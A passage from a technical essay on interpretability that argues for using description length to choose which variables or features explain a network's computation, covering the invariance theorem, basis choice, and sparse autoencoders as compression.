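| 10 | 219 bits | 110 bits |

Adding the new variable shortens the total description if two or more outputs use it, but lengthens it if only one does. This gives a reason to include a feature whether or not English has a name for it. But a high-order interaction can also have a short description. In this code, the parity of all twenty input bits takes only 4.4 bits to describe, fewer than a single variable, because there is only one set of twenty.

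Counting the bits needed to define each variable also prevents a computation from being hidden in the choice of variables. Defining an arbitrary true/false function of twenty bits as a new variable takes about a million bits, as many as writing out the function. An alignment map that memorises its inputs would need a similarly long description. Researchers who train probes faced this problem earlier. Sutter and colleagues list description length among the remedies those researchers tried, but none of these ended the debate about how complex a probe may be.

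The obvious objection is that lengths depend on the language too, and Miller's speakers would start from other variables. The invariance theorem, which goes back to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s, limits how much this matters. Let L_U(x) be the length of the shortest description of x in a language U that can express any computation, and L_V(x) the same for another such language V. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages but not on x, such that

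L_U(x) ≤ L_V(x) + c

This can be proved by writing a program in U that translates from V and putting it in front of the shortest description in V. The constant c is the length of that program.

For two linear bases of twenty bits, the translator consists of a 400-bit matrix and a short program that applies it. This is negligible next to the million bits of a truth table, but much larger than the 13-bit difference in description length between a ten-bit parity and a single variable. The theorem therefore gives no basis for choosing which variables to use for one parity.

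The starting language matters less when there are more functions to describe. Suppose a network computes many functions that are each the product of two old variables, and a researcher starts from a randomly recoded basis. Describing each product takes 12.0 bits in the old variables but about 21 in the new ones. Once there are about 44 such products, the total description is shorter if the researcher first defines the old variables, which takes 400 bits. Beyond that point, researchers who started with different languages have the same reason to adopt the same variables. This justification depends on many functions sharing the variables, so a single function could not provide it.

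Description length and sparsity can favor different feature dictionaries. In the earlier example of objects in three colors and three shapes, suppose that all combinations are equally common and that each activation is the sum of a color direction and a shape direction. Identifying an object takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3.2 bits with the six separate features and log₂ 9 bits, which is the same, with the nine combined ones. The six-feature dictionary gives the shorter total description because it has fewer directions to define, but the nine-feature dictionary is sparser because each object activates one feature instead of two. If "blue square" had its own direction that was not the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, the extra features might be worth defining.

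Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for communicating activations and look for the features that give the shortest description at a given accuracy. For images of handwritten digits, these features were line segments. Features for whole memorised digits are sparser but need a larger dictionary, and tiny fragments need too many active features per image. They argue that minimising description length can prevent some of the unwanted splitting of features that occurs when training rewards sparsity alone. They also require each feature to be understandable separately, so their method partly assumes that features combine simply.

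The result still depends on how accurately the code must reproduce the activations, since a stricter standard can justify more features. The variables that give a short description of one layer's activations may also differ from those the later layers compute with. The description would be evidence for the variables the network itself uses only if it also covered the later computation and its length included what is needed to describe the interactions there.
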